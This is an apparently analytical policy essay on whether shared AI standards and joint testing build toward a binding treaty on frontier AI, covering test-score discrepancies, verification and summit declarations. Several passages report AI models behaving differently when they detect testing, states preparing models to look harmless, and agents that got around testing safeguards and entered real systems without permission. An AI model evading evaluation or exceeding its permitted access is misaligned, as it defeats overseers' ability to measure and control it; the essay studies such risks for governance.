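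### Why some baselines rise and others stay put

Governments have repeatedly tightened their limits on car exhaust. The EU allowed new diesel cars 0.50 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre in 2000 and 0.08 from 2014. Other countries copied the European steps, and India skipped one of them in 2020 to catch up. The first limits did not prevent stricter ones, partly because manufacturers redesign their cars every few years anyway and partly because each new limit applied to all manufacturers from the same date.

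The emissions test improved much more slowly than the limit. European regulators measured emissions in a laboratory, using a gentle driving cycle from the 1970s. Manufacturers built cars that did well on it, and Volkswagen used illegal software to recognise official tests. In 2014 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, found that new diesels emitted about seven times the limit on the road. The EU began phasing in road tests and a more realistic laboratory cycle in 2017. A government can therefore tighten a limit several times with little effect if the test stays easy.

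Most of the limits that the United States set on workplace chemicals in 1971 still apply. That year the new workplace safety agency, OSHA, made existing voluntary standards binding, which a 1970 law let it do without its usual procedure. Most of the limits came from a list that a private association of industrial hygienists had published in 1968. OSHA tried to tighten 212 limits at once in 1989, but a court threw out the rule in 1992 because the agency had not justified each change separately.

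The private association has revised its own list every year, so the voluntary standard kept improving while the binding copy stayed the same. This counts against the incrementalist view that legal force is the natural next step for a good standard. But lawmakers could have avoided the gap between the two standards. They made the first limits easy to adopt and later ones hard to change, whereas the members of the Montreal Protocol had a quick procedure for tightening theirs.

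California's rule on furniture fires lasted almost as long. From 1975 the state required the foam in furniture to resist a small flame, and manufacturers across the country added flame-retardant chemicals to meet the test. Evidence grew that the chemicals were harmful and did little to prevent fires, but California didn't replace the test until 2013. Furniture makers had adapted to it, but the strongest resistance to changing it came from the chemical companies, which lobbied hard to keep the test that had created the market for their products. Auditors and consultants who sell help with ISO/IEC 42001 could develop a similar interest in preserving that AI standard.

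ISO/IEC 42001 gives regulators little to tighten. Limits for cars and chemicals are numbers that a government can lower, but this standard lets developers decide which risks to accept. Later editions could require better records and more thorough assessments without changing that. ISO has revised its environmental standard, ISO 14001, several times since 1996 without adding a limit on pollution.

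### What the standards bodies can keep up with

Standards for frontier AI might need much faster revision than standards for cars. ISO takes 18 to 36 months to develop a standard, according to Roberts and Ziosi. If METR's time horizon continued to double every 3.6 months, it would grow 32-fold in 18 months and about a thousandfold in 36.

Roberts and Ziosi studied this problem in the case of fairness in large language models. Older methods for assessing fairness suit systems that sort people into groups, such as applicants to interview or reject. Deciding what would make a general-purpose model's output fair is harder. Laws also differ between countries. One interviewee said it would be illegal in Britain to use a standard built on an American rule of thumb that compares how often employers select people from different groups. Standards bodies work by consensus and prefer technical questions,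 so they tend to agree on a procedure and leave out the disputed value, which may be how a management-system standard ends up without a limit.

One interviewee contrasted company representatives who spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society experts who struggle to find five. Some large technology companies place experts on several national committees, each of which has one vote at ISO. Other developers, including OpenAI, were largely absent. Attempts to include more people had slowed the work further, because newcomers sometimes reopened nearly settled questions.

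Roberts and Ziosi considered letting newer organisations replace the traditional bodies, as happened with the internet. But internet companies needed common protocols for their products to work, whereas AI companies don't need a safety standard for theirs to work. Faster procedures within ISO would still be slow and would leave less time to notice if a company had written the rules in its own favour.

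Instead, they want the traditional bodies' more agile partners to add detailed technical specifications to general standards. For example, a standard could require developers to test for dangerous abilities, and a specification could list the current tests. Standards for shipping containers don't need this second layer because a container's dimensions stay fixed, while an AI system can change with a software update.

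Like a duty added on top of the standard, this arrangement would reduce lock-in because developers could keep their certificates while the tests became stricter. It would also give a lot of power to whoever wrote the specifications, since an industry group that wrote them could keep the tests easy without changing the standard.

Roberts and Ziosi thought the ISO and IEC committee on AI had weak links to the AI safety institutes, which have much of the relevant expertise. The committee already had a formal connection to MLCommons, an industry consortium that writes AI benchmarks. Governments might agree more easily on tests for dangerous abilities than on tests for fairness, because no government wants amateurs to make pathogens. But tests for dangerous abilities would be harder to share, because the committee has 45 participating countries and a detailed test of whether an AI can help build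 a biological weapon could itself help someone build one.

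## How much of a security regime shared testing supplies

Tests for dangerous abilities are closer than management-system standards to what a treaty might restrict, and government institutes have worked together on testing methods since 2024. A binding security regime would also require governments to agree on definitions, on how dangerous a model may be, and on how to measure the danger. It would need independent inspectors with access to the models, a duty for states to report accidents, and a way to respond when a state broke the rules. By December 2026, governments had made the most progress on test methods and almost none on responding to violations.

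### The network of testing institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began work in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Its *Mission Statement* (2024) describes the member institutes as technical organisations, and membership gives no institute authority over another country's developers. In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

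China is not among the network's members listed in July 2026 in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a notice from Britain's AI Security Institute. No Chinese institute took part in the network's published joint tests. When the network tested models in Mandarin, Singapore ran the tests and Australia repeated them. China has been building its own institutions, including a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation in Shanghai with 29 participating countries, according to The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026).

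China's absence from the AI testing network does little harm to the science, but a treaty would need methods that both the United States and China trust. The seismologists who designed the test-ban network included Americans and Soviets from the start. American participation in the AI network has also been uneven. The US government published the AI network's list of agreed testing practices in February 2026, in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, but it did not take part in the third and largest joint test the year before.

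### How far the testers' results differed

| Joint test | Models tested | What the institutes measured | Who ran the main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | One open model, Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, and questions in 14 languages | Britain, Singapore, United States |
| February 2025 | Two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Safeguards in ten languages; hacking ability | Singapore for safeguards, Britain for hacking |
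| July 2025 | One closed and three open models, all unnamed | Whether AI agents commit fraud or leak private information, in nine languages; hacking ability | Singapore for fraud and leaks; Britain, Australia and the EU for hacking |

Most of these tests used open models, which anyone can download, so the institutes didn't need a developer's permission. The exercises therefore provide a lot of evidence about testing methods but little about getting access to models.

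In the first exercise, three institutes put the same questions to the same model. Their scores appear in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*:

| Institute | Mathematics, % correct | Reading comprehension, score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2 (89.9 before correction) | 77.5 |
| Britain | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

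The mathematics scores initially differed by 6.5 points. The institutes shared their code and read through the model's answers together. They traced the gap to limits on answer length and to how their software picked out the final number. After they fixed these problems, the gap was 1.6 points.

The reading scores differed by more than 9 points because the teams had deliberately given the model different instructions. The Americans asked it to reason step by step and spent longer improving the wording. All three scores are valid, since each describes what the model does under particular conditions. But if a treaty forbade the release of any model that scored above 80 on such a test, the same model would break the rule when tested in Washington but not in London or Singapore. A government testing its own developer's model would have a reason to choose the plainest instructions, to keep the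 score low.

The second exercise produced 6,000 translated prompts and 130,000 samples from one of its hacking tests. In the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), its organisers warned against reading the results as evidence of whether a model was unsafe or fit for release. Human reviewers also found that the AI model made mistakes when scoring the answers, especially in languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi.

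The third exercise tested agents, which use tools and carry out tasks in several steps. Its fraud and privacy tests used simulated tools, so a model could try to send stolen data without actually sending any. At best, in a few combinations of model and risk, agents handled about 60 to 70% of tasks safely, compared with about 99% for chatbots in the earlier exercise, though the comparison is rough because the models and tasks differed. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the two AI judges disagreed with human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases. In most languages the judges were too lenient, which would help a state that was hiding a dangerous model.

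The hacking tests showed another difficulty in writing a limit, which is that a model's results can vary between attempts. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that on one set of 79 tasks, one model solved 39 tasks on some attempts but not on others, and the other model did so on 45. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task 20% of the time, a single attempt will usually suggest that it can't do the task. With ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. A rule that forbids models "able to" do something therefore has to specify the number of attempts.

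Even the published accounts conflict over which model did worse when testers made its answers more random. Seah and colleagues found that it was model E, while the British summary attributes this result to the other model, F. Somebody probably mixed up the labels. Such a mix-up matters little in a research exercise but would matter a lot if one government were accusing another of a breach.

These problems are mostly a reason to continue joint testing, since the institutes found them by comparing results and have corrected some of them. Their first best-practice guide, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), tells testers to record every setting, run several trials and keep the questions used for the final score separate from those used to adjust the test. It covers tests that software can score automatically. It leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards,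 tests of agents, experiments on whether a model helps people do something they otherwise couldn't, and the interpretation of results. A treaty on dangerous models would need all of these. The network plans further guidance, especially on agents.

### Who controls a test

Taking part in a joint test does not make a country able to run one. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) coded what every member did in the three exercises and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring rules. There is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any exercise, so national wealth does not fully explain which countries run them. The records don't show whether either country wanted a larger role.

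This division of labour is sensible for a research project, but under a treaty, a government that could not repeat a test would have to trust another government's result before accusing a third government of cheating. Adan and colleagues therefore want each participant to have direct access to the models and lead part of the work. As of October 2026, more than a year after the third joint exercise, they had found no later one.

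Access to unreleased models mostly depends on the developer. In late 2024 the American and British institutes tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, under voluntary agreements. In August 2026 the White House completed a framework for testing models' hacking abilities. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes this framework as voluntary too.

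By September 2026 several frontier companies were calling for outside evaluators to work inside them. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations set out terms for this in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to examine training and safeguards as well as finished models, and to control what they publish. They also say a frontier company should not own the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make the evaluator's pay depend on the findings. These conditions would make evaluators more independent of companies, but an evaluator invited in by a company still has no right to enter another country's military laboratory.

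The Paris Declaration of 9 November 2026 has a similar limit. Nine governments and nine companies signed it, including Britain, France, Japan and Canada, and Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) does not list the United States, China, Google or Meta as signatories. Those who signed promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and a shared public store of results. Developers agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them a lot of discretion over when to do so.

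The European Commission has a firmer right of access. Under the AI Act, it can demand access to a general-purpose model and its source code, appoint independent experts to evaluate the model, and fine a developer that refuses. This shows that governments can make testing compulsory. But the power applies to models that companies offer in the EU, and the act does not cover systems that states use only for defence or national security.

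### What companies report under the Hiroshima Process

In 2023 the G7 started the Hiroshima AI Process and agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD launched a framework for companies to report how they follow the code, and it publishes their reports. Nineteen organisations filed the first reports (OECD, *A milestone in international AI transparency*), and the first round eventually produced 25 (OECD, *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*). Those reporting included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI (EACCNY, *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers*).

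The OECD launched a simpler second version in May 2026, partly to attract smaller firms. OECD (2026) lists more than 50 organisations that promised to use it, including Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, as well as a preparatory school and the Paris public transport company. Anthropic and Google are not on the list, though an organisation can file at any time. Having more participants generally improves transparency, but it adds little to what governments know about frontier models if most of the newcomers don't build them.

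Participants report every year and attest that their answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* notes that the OECD lists participants on its website but does not treat the listing as an endorsement or certification.

Nuclear inspectors also begin with a declaration, so a yearly report could be a useful start. But a nuclear declaration states how much material a plant holds, which inspectors can verify by measuring. The Hiroshima reports mainly describe how a company manages risk. To turn them into treaty declarations, governments would have to make them compulsory and require facts inspectors could check, such as the number of advanced chips at each site and the largest models trained there.

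### Testing a developer that has something to hide

A developer that wants the test to work fixes broken software, suggests good instructions and supplies the version it plans to release. This help matters because testers can easily underestimate what a model can do. In the third joint exercise, the models ran into faults in the test environment on 13 to 40% of the hacking tasks they failed. A state concealing a breach would have no reason to help testers and could produce a misleading result in several ways.

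A state could control what inspectors see by offering an older or weaker version of a model, or by letting them ask it questions without examining its weights. Inspectors could take a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. But this would prove that they had inspected the model the state uses only if they could also take a fingerprint from the computers running that model.

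A state could also leave a model off its declaration. Better tests don't help with a model that nobody submits, just as accounting for declared nuclear material gave little warning of Iraq's secret programme. Satellites can find a large data centre, but their images don't show whether its chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check this in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Advanced chips would occasionally save a copy of the weights held in their memory. Developers would keep records of each large training run, and inspectors would examine a random sample of chips to see whether the saved weights matched a declared run. If a secret run used 2% of a country's chips, a sample of 100 would have an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of including at least one of them. If the state kept those chips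 at a site the inspectors didn't know about, the chance would be zero, so governments would also have to track who buys advanced chips.

Models may also behave differently when something suggests they are being tested. NAAIMES warns that this can make results a poor guide to real use, and that a model may notice a test without mentioning it. More realistic tests can reduce the problem, and a cooperative developer can help investigators look for it. Under a treaty, inspectors would also have to consider that a state might have prepared a model to look harmless. A low score would then be weak evidence of safety, although a high score would still be good evidence of danger.

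A simple calculation shows how much improving the tests can help inspectors catch a breach. Let *d* be the chance that inspectors learn of a forbidden model, *a* the chance that they then get access to the real version, and *t* the chance that their test then reveals what the model can do. If there is no other way to prove a breach, they catch it with probability *d* × *a* × *t*.

| | *d* | *a* | *t* | Chance of catching the breach |
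|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 19% |
| Perfect tests | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1 | 24% |
| Better search for hidden models | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 38% |

With these invented numbers, perfect tests would not raise the chance of catching a cheater to the one in three needed for deterrence in the earlier example of two rivals, but doubling the chance of finding hidden models would. Better tests would matter much more if inspectors already knew about nearly every large model. Shared testing mostly raises *t*, and the network has published no work on finding undeclared models.

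### What a treaty could reuse

| Part of a regime | What existed in December 2026 | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | The OECD's definition of an AI system; the network's glossary of testing terms | An agreed definition of a model dangerous enough to restrict |
| Danger thresholds | Limits that companies set for themselves; compute thresholds in some laws | A level of danger that states have agreed to forbid |
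| Test methods | Three joint exercises and a guide to automated tests | Agreed tests of dangerous abilities, with rules for interpreting them |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements; the European Commission's legal powers | A right to examine another state's models, including military ones |
| Independent inspectors | Institute staff and private evaluators | An inspectorate that rival states accept |
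| Incident reporting | Some domestic laws; the planned US–China incident channel | A duty on states to report, using common categories |
| Response to breach | Fines on companies under domestic law | Any agreed penalty for a state |

Much of the basic testing toolkit would carry over unchanged to a security regime. Inspect and Moonshot, the British and Singaporean programs that the network uses, can run a treaty's tests as easily as those of a research exercise. The rules on recording settings, the statistical methods and most of the glossary would carry over too. Staff who have spent months working out why two scores differ would be valuable to an inspectorate.

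A treaty would require redesigned tests. The joint exercises relied heavily on public questions, which a developer can use to train a model. A treaty would need secret questions that each side trusted the other not to have seen. It would also need fixed settings, a minimum number of attempts and a procedure for disputed results. Access agreements would have to become legal rights, and inspectors would need a mandate from both rivals.

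Incident reporting needs a similar change. In the Paris Declaration, governments and companies agreed to share information on serious incidents and to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. That could produce a common reporting form and a list of incident types. A treaty could reuse both, but it would still have to require states to report their own accidents, including embarrassing ones.

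Standards work contributes very little to the remaining parts of a security regime. A good test can show that a model completes 60% of a set of hacking tasks, but governments have to decide whether to forbid such a model and what they would give up to punish a state that built one anyway. Finding hidden models depends on chip records, intelligence and the right to enter sites, which are outside the institutes' current work.

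The network could learn more about this gap without waiting for a treaty. In each published exercise, every participant wanted an accurate result. In the next one, a member could play a state with something to hide, while the others tried to find out which models it had and what those models could do. The institutes could begin with open models and their own computers, and invite Chinese experts to play either side.

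## Whether diplomats lost sight of catastrophic risk

The testing network grew out of a series of summits that began in 2023 with a warning about catastrophic harm from AI. By February 2026 the summit declarations had stopped mentioning such harm. People who worry that standards displace binding rules could blame shared standards for this, since they give diplomats something easier to agree on. They would have to show that diplomats' attention is limited and that standards work took up attention that would otherwise have gone to catastrophic risk.

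### Why attention is scarce

Leaders have little time for any one subject, and small countries are also short of diplomats. The political scientist Diana Panke found that some countries often miss votes in the UN General Assembly partly because they lack money and staff. Many governments are also new to AI. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the Global Dialogue in July 2026 had never taken part in any discussion of AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). High-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six, according to World Bank figures in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). A country with only one official working on AI may have to choose between a workshop on testing and a meeting about a treaty.

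In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in which the public discovers a problem with alarm, expects a quick solution, learns what a solution would require, and turns to something else. The offices that governments set up during the alarm usually survive and keep doing some work. The AI safety institutes fit this description fairly well.

Petya Alexandrova, Marcello Carammia and Arco Timmermans studied the conclusions EU leaders issued after their summits from 1975 to 2010. Attention to a subject mostly changed gradually, with occasional large jumps. Because the agenda had limited room, much more attention to one subject meant less for others.

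So one subject can crowd out another for leaders' attention, but the two need not be related. An hour spent on AI standards may come out of time for fisheries. Suppose leaders spend 10 hours a year on AI, 6 of them on catastrophic risk, and two years later they spend 40 hours, 15 of them on catastrophic risk. Its share has fallen from 60% to 37.5%, but it gets two and a half times as many of the hours that negotiators need.

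AI in general has gained attention. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said that 135 leaders raised it at the General Assembly in September 2026, up from three in 2017. The Center on International Cooperation counted slightly fewer for the same week. Neither count separates leaders who spoke about catastrophe from those who spoke about jobs or access to computers.

### The four summits on one scale

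The summit declarations are easier to compare. They can be placed on a scale that runs from ignoring catastrophic risk to limiting it:

- 0: the text names no catastrophic danger;
- 1: it names one;
- 2: governments promise to study it or test for it;
- 3: they promise to work out thresholds of danger;
- 4: they accept a limit.

| | Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul ministers, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
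|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place of catastrophic risk | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier models | "Severe risks", such as help with biological weapons or escape from human oversight | None | None |
| Commitment on it | Shared research, tests and national policies | Proposals on thresholds before the Paris summit | None; a mention of earlier voluntary commitments | None; a mention of "industry-led voluntary measures" on security |
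| Step on the scale | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Shared tests and standards | Evaluation metrics and testing tools | Testing guidelines and interoperable safety work | A passing mention of "policy standards" | A voluntary collection of tools and benchmarks |
| Uses of "risk" or "risks" | 17 | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| Who signed | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | 27 countries and the EU, including the United States but not China | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, including China but not the United States or Britain | 87 countries, the EU and a UN farming fund, including the United States, China and Britain |

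The later declarations are shorter, but not by nearly enough to explain the change in the word counts.

At Bletchley Park in England, the US and China both signed a warning about catastrophic risks from AI. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) says the signatories planned to study the risks together and write national policies that might differ. A smaller group, which did not include China, went further on testing. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten countries and the EU agreed with leading companies on the importance of working together on safety tests.

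In Seoul, ministers planned to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, according to the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* described this as the first time countries had agreed to develop shared thresholds. The ministers promised only to make proposals and had no duty to respect them, but this came closer to a limit than anything else in the series.

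The proposals were due before the next summit, in Paris. The statement from that summit, on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), contains no thresholds. Its main subjects are access to AI, jobs, energy and development, and the only risks it mentions are to the integrity of information. Down To Earth's *AI Summit 2025* (2025) reported that the United States and Britain did not sign. Their reasons differed. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, while the British government complained that the text did too little on national security.

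A year later, governments left the words "risk" and "safety" out of the declaration in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026). More of them signed it than any of the other declarations, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives a later total of 91 countries and organisations. Research on broad, shallow treaties would suggest that a text that asks for less is easier to sign. But the United States and China had both signed the Bletchley text even though it named a catastrophe.

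Summit declarations show what a host could get dozens of governments to accept, so they are an imperfect measure of what diplomats care about. In the same period, the EU finished its code of practice for the most dangerous general-purpose models, and the testing institutes ran two of their joint exercises. Work on catastrophic risk had moved from leaders to regulators and technical staff. Military AI was never on the summits' agenda. Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) notes that the Paris text, like those of previous summits, concerns only civil uses.

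### The return in autumn 2026

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Norway, Finland, Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and other countries published a joint appeal. The Finnish president's version, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), lists 20 countries and the European Commission. The appeal calls on companies to accept mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators, and on governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents.

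In their last request, the signatories ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that would set standards, "enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". That puts the Call for Control at about step 3, although it is a request and not a promise. The signatories did not propose a threshold or say what states should do once they had convened. But they asked for both common standards and verification in the same short document, which counts against the view that governments can attend to only one of them.

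The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were missing from the first list of signatories, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. By 20 November, 32 states had signed.

Two days after the appeal, France brought the subject to the UN Security Council. Executives from three AI companies briefed the Council amid warnings that AI systems could soon improve themselves and escape human control, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Xinhua reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for common standards to measure capabilities and assess risks, and that Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed systems of evaluation and verification and narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. France's foreign minister wanted states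 to write rules together at the UN, but the American representative said that fast progress was no reason to pause, according to 尚 and 谭.

A ban of the kind Amodei described would mostly repeat the Biological Weapons Convention. It would go further if it also required states to stop companies from releasing models that could help an amateur make a biological weapon.

On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call, which the Dutch government publishes as the Paris Declaration. Counts of the signatories differ. Stanciuc reports six countries and ten companies in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists nine companies and nine countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and Britain. Macron later spoke of 18 heads of state and government, so more leaders had probably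 joined by then.

The Paris Call names dangers that the 2025 Paris summit left out, including misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and loss of control over a model. Developers promised to build ways to shut down models they control, including during training. Policymakers promised secure channels for whistleblowers. The text is at step 2 because it includes a promise of a shared evaluation framework but no thresholds, deadlines or penalties.

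Britain, France and Japan were among the governments missing from the first list for the Call for Control, but they signed a text that asked for less. The weaker text may have given them a way to avoid the stronger one. They may also have wanted companies to take part, or Macron may simply have preferred to lead an appeal of his own.

At the Bridgetown summit, held in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres asked governments for a framework within a year. They could start with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Three days before the summit, Gill had said of the framework, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation". Countries would use it to build their own safety institutions. The summit's organisers planned no negotiated outcome and left out military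 uses.

Much of the discussion in Bridgetown concerned countries that buy AI from abroad. Prime Minister Mia Mottley wanted small states to be able to cut off a foreign company's models in an emergency, as a condition of sale. The summit's call to action mostly asked for investment in the Global South. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, about eleven months before his deadline, so somebody else will have to press governments to meet it.

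### What explains the drift and the return

The later summit declarations say less about both standards and catastrophic risk. The Seoul ministers, who came closest to setting a threshold, also wanted testing guidelines and interoperable methods, and the leaders' declaration there endorsed compatible national rules. Hosts seem to have pursued both kinds of work when they worried about frontier AI and neither when they had other priorities. Four summits are too few to establish a pattern, but if standards work had pushed catastrophic risk aside, the later declarations should have said more about standards as they said less about catastrophe.

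Events in autumn 2026 are even harder to reconcile with the view that standards work distracted diplomats from catastrophic risk. Leaders began to mention catastrophic risk in their speeches again while the standards work was still growing. That year, the testing network published its first guide and the OECD launched the second version of its reporting framework. Standards may have delayed leaders' return to the subject, but nothing in the order of events suggests that they did.

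Changes of government explain more of the drift. President Trump took office three weeks before the Paris summit and had already revoked Biden's AI order. But the French government had chosen a broader agenda while Biden was still president, and the Seoul declaration called the next meeting the "AI Action Summit" in May 2024, months before the American election. India then "widened the lens" to economic and social development, in the words of The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Many of the new participants had more immediate worries than losing control of a model, such as whether they could afford AI at all. Trump was still president when the subject came back that autumn, so a change of government in Washington was not the cause.

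Commercial competition is also consistent with the drift away from catastrophic risk. Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI around the Paris summit, and *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports a $200 billion boost for India. A host courting AI companies has reason not to open with a warning about their products. But the race for investment had not eased by September 2026, so competition can't explain the return to catastrophic risk.

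The incidents of 2026 can explain why leaders issued the Call for Control. In it, they wrote that they were acting because AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and entered real systems without permission. OpenAI's agents had done this to Hugging Face in July, and the head of Hugging Face was among those who addressed the Security Council. Nothing comparable had happened before the Paris and New Delhi summits. Leaders also cited warnings from scientists and company executives, and more capable models probably led to both the warnings and the incidents. Most of these governments had signed the New Delhi text only seven months earlier, which makes it less likely that they were using the incidents to justify something they already wanted to do.

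This supports the view that shocks affect when governments pay attention more than standards do. The incidents were fairly mild, and no government needed a disaster before it paid attention. If Anthony Downs was right about the issue-attention cycle, attention will fade again as leaders learn what they would have to give up to impose limits, unless new incidents sustain it.

### Whether the same officials do both jobs

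Standards work can take attention from a treaty only where the same people or money would serve both. EU documents show some overlap. The Council of the European Union's *END OF WRITTEN PROCEDURE* (2025) lists the Council's telecommunications staff as the contact for approving the Paris statement. They opened the procedure on 5 February and closed it the next evening, with every member government in favour. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) shows that the draft for New Delhi went to the working party on telecommunications a year later. That working party had also negotiated the AI Act.

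The EU officials who handle summit declarations are specialists in digital regulation. Other working parties deal with arms control, and experts at CEN and CENELEC, many of them from companies, write the technical standards. A treaty on frontier AI would need the telecommunications officials for its definitions and the arms control officials for its inspections. The telecommunications officials could be overloaded, but work on standards takes little of the arms control officials' time. Two documents from one institution are weak evidence, though, and governments seldom publish how many diplomats work on each subject.

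The people working on shared AI standards and those working on binding security rules probably overlap most in three places. A small foreign ministry may have one person for everything to do with AI. Leaders and their closest advisers handle both subjects, if briefly. The testing institutes employ the engineers a government would ask about verification, so engineers writing a guide to automated tests have less time to work on finding hidden models.

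Standards work can take time from a treaty, or train people to write one, only if the same staff work on both. That depends on whether governments give the institutes' engineers any treaty work. By December 2026, no government had publicly asked its institute to design a way to verify compliance with an international limit.

### How each side reads the new declarations

Incrementalists can quote the Paris Call, whose signatories wrote that earlier efforts had "laid the groundwork for concrete cooperation" and named the Hiroshima process, the Seoul commitments and the Call for Control. When companies made the Seoul commitments in 2024, the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* quoted Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, as saying the commitments would help lay the foundation for domestic regulation, and Yoshua Bengio as saying that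 regulatory measures would have to accompany them. When the incidents came, governments already had a testing network and a vocabulary of thresholds, and they needed only weeks to agree on a text.

In a video message to the Bridgetown summit, Macron argued for giving such a text some force by requiring companies to accept the principles of the Paris Call before they could sell in a market, allAfrica reported. The Montreal Protocol used trade in a similar way to make staying outside expensive. If the EU and Japan adopted the idea, companies would have to accept a voluntary document to do business there. But it would bind companies, not states, and its principles leave developers a lot of discretion.

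Critics say three years of declarations have produced no limits. The thresholds promised in Seoul never appeared in a summit text, and in 2026 leaders again called for them to be explored. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Paris Call lacks enforcement power. More than 60 civil society organisations and experts want a global moratorium on frontier AI instead, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. On this reading, diplomats noticed the danger again but then focused on evaluation frameworks.

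That is a better argument for crowding out than the claim that diplomats forgot about catastrophic risk. But none of the signatories had offered to accept a limit in September, and the two countries with the most capable models had signed neither text.

The next evidence may come from Britain, whose prime minister said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during its coming G20 presidency. Incrementalists will have a good example if the British government proposes thresholds there and cites the Paris Call as their basis, while critics will have one if it tells other governments that the Paris Call already covers the problem.
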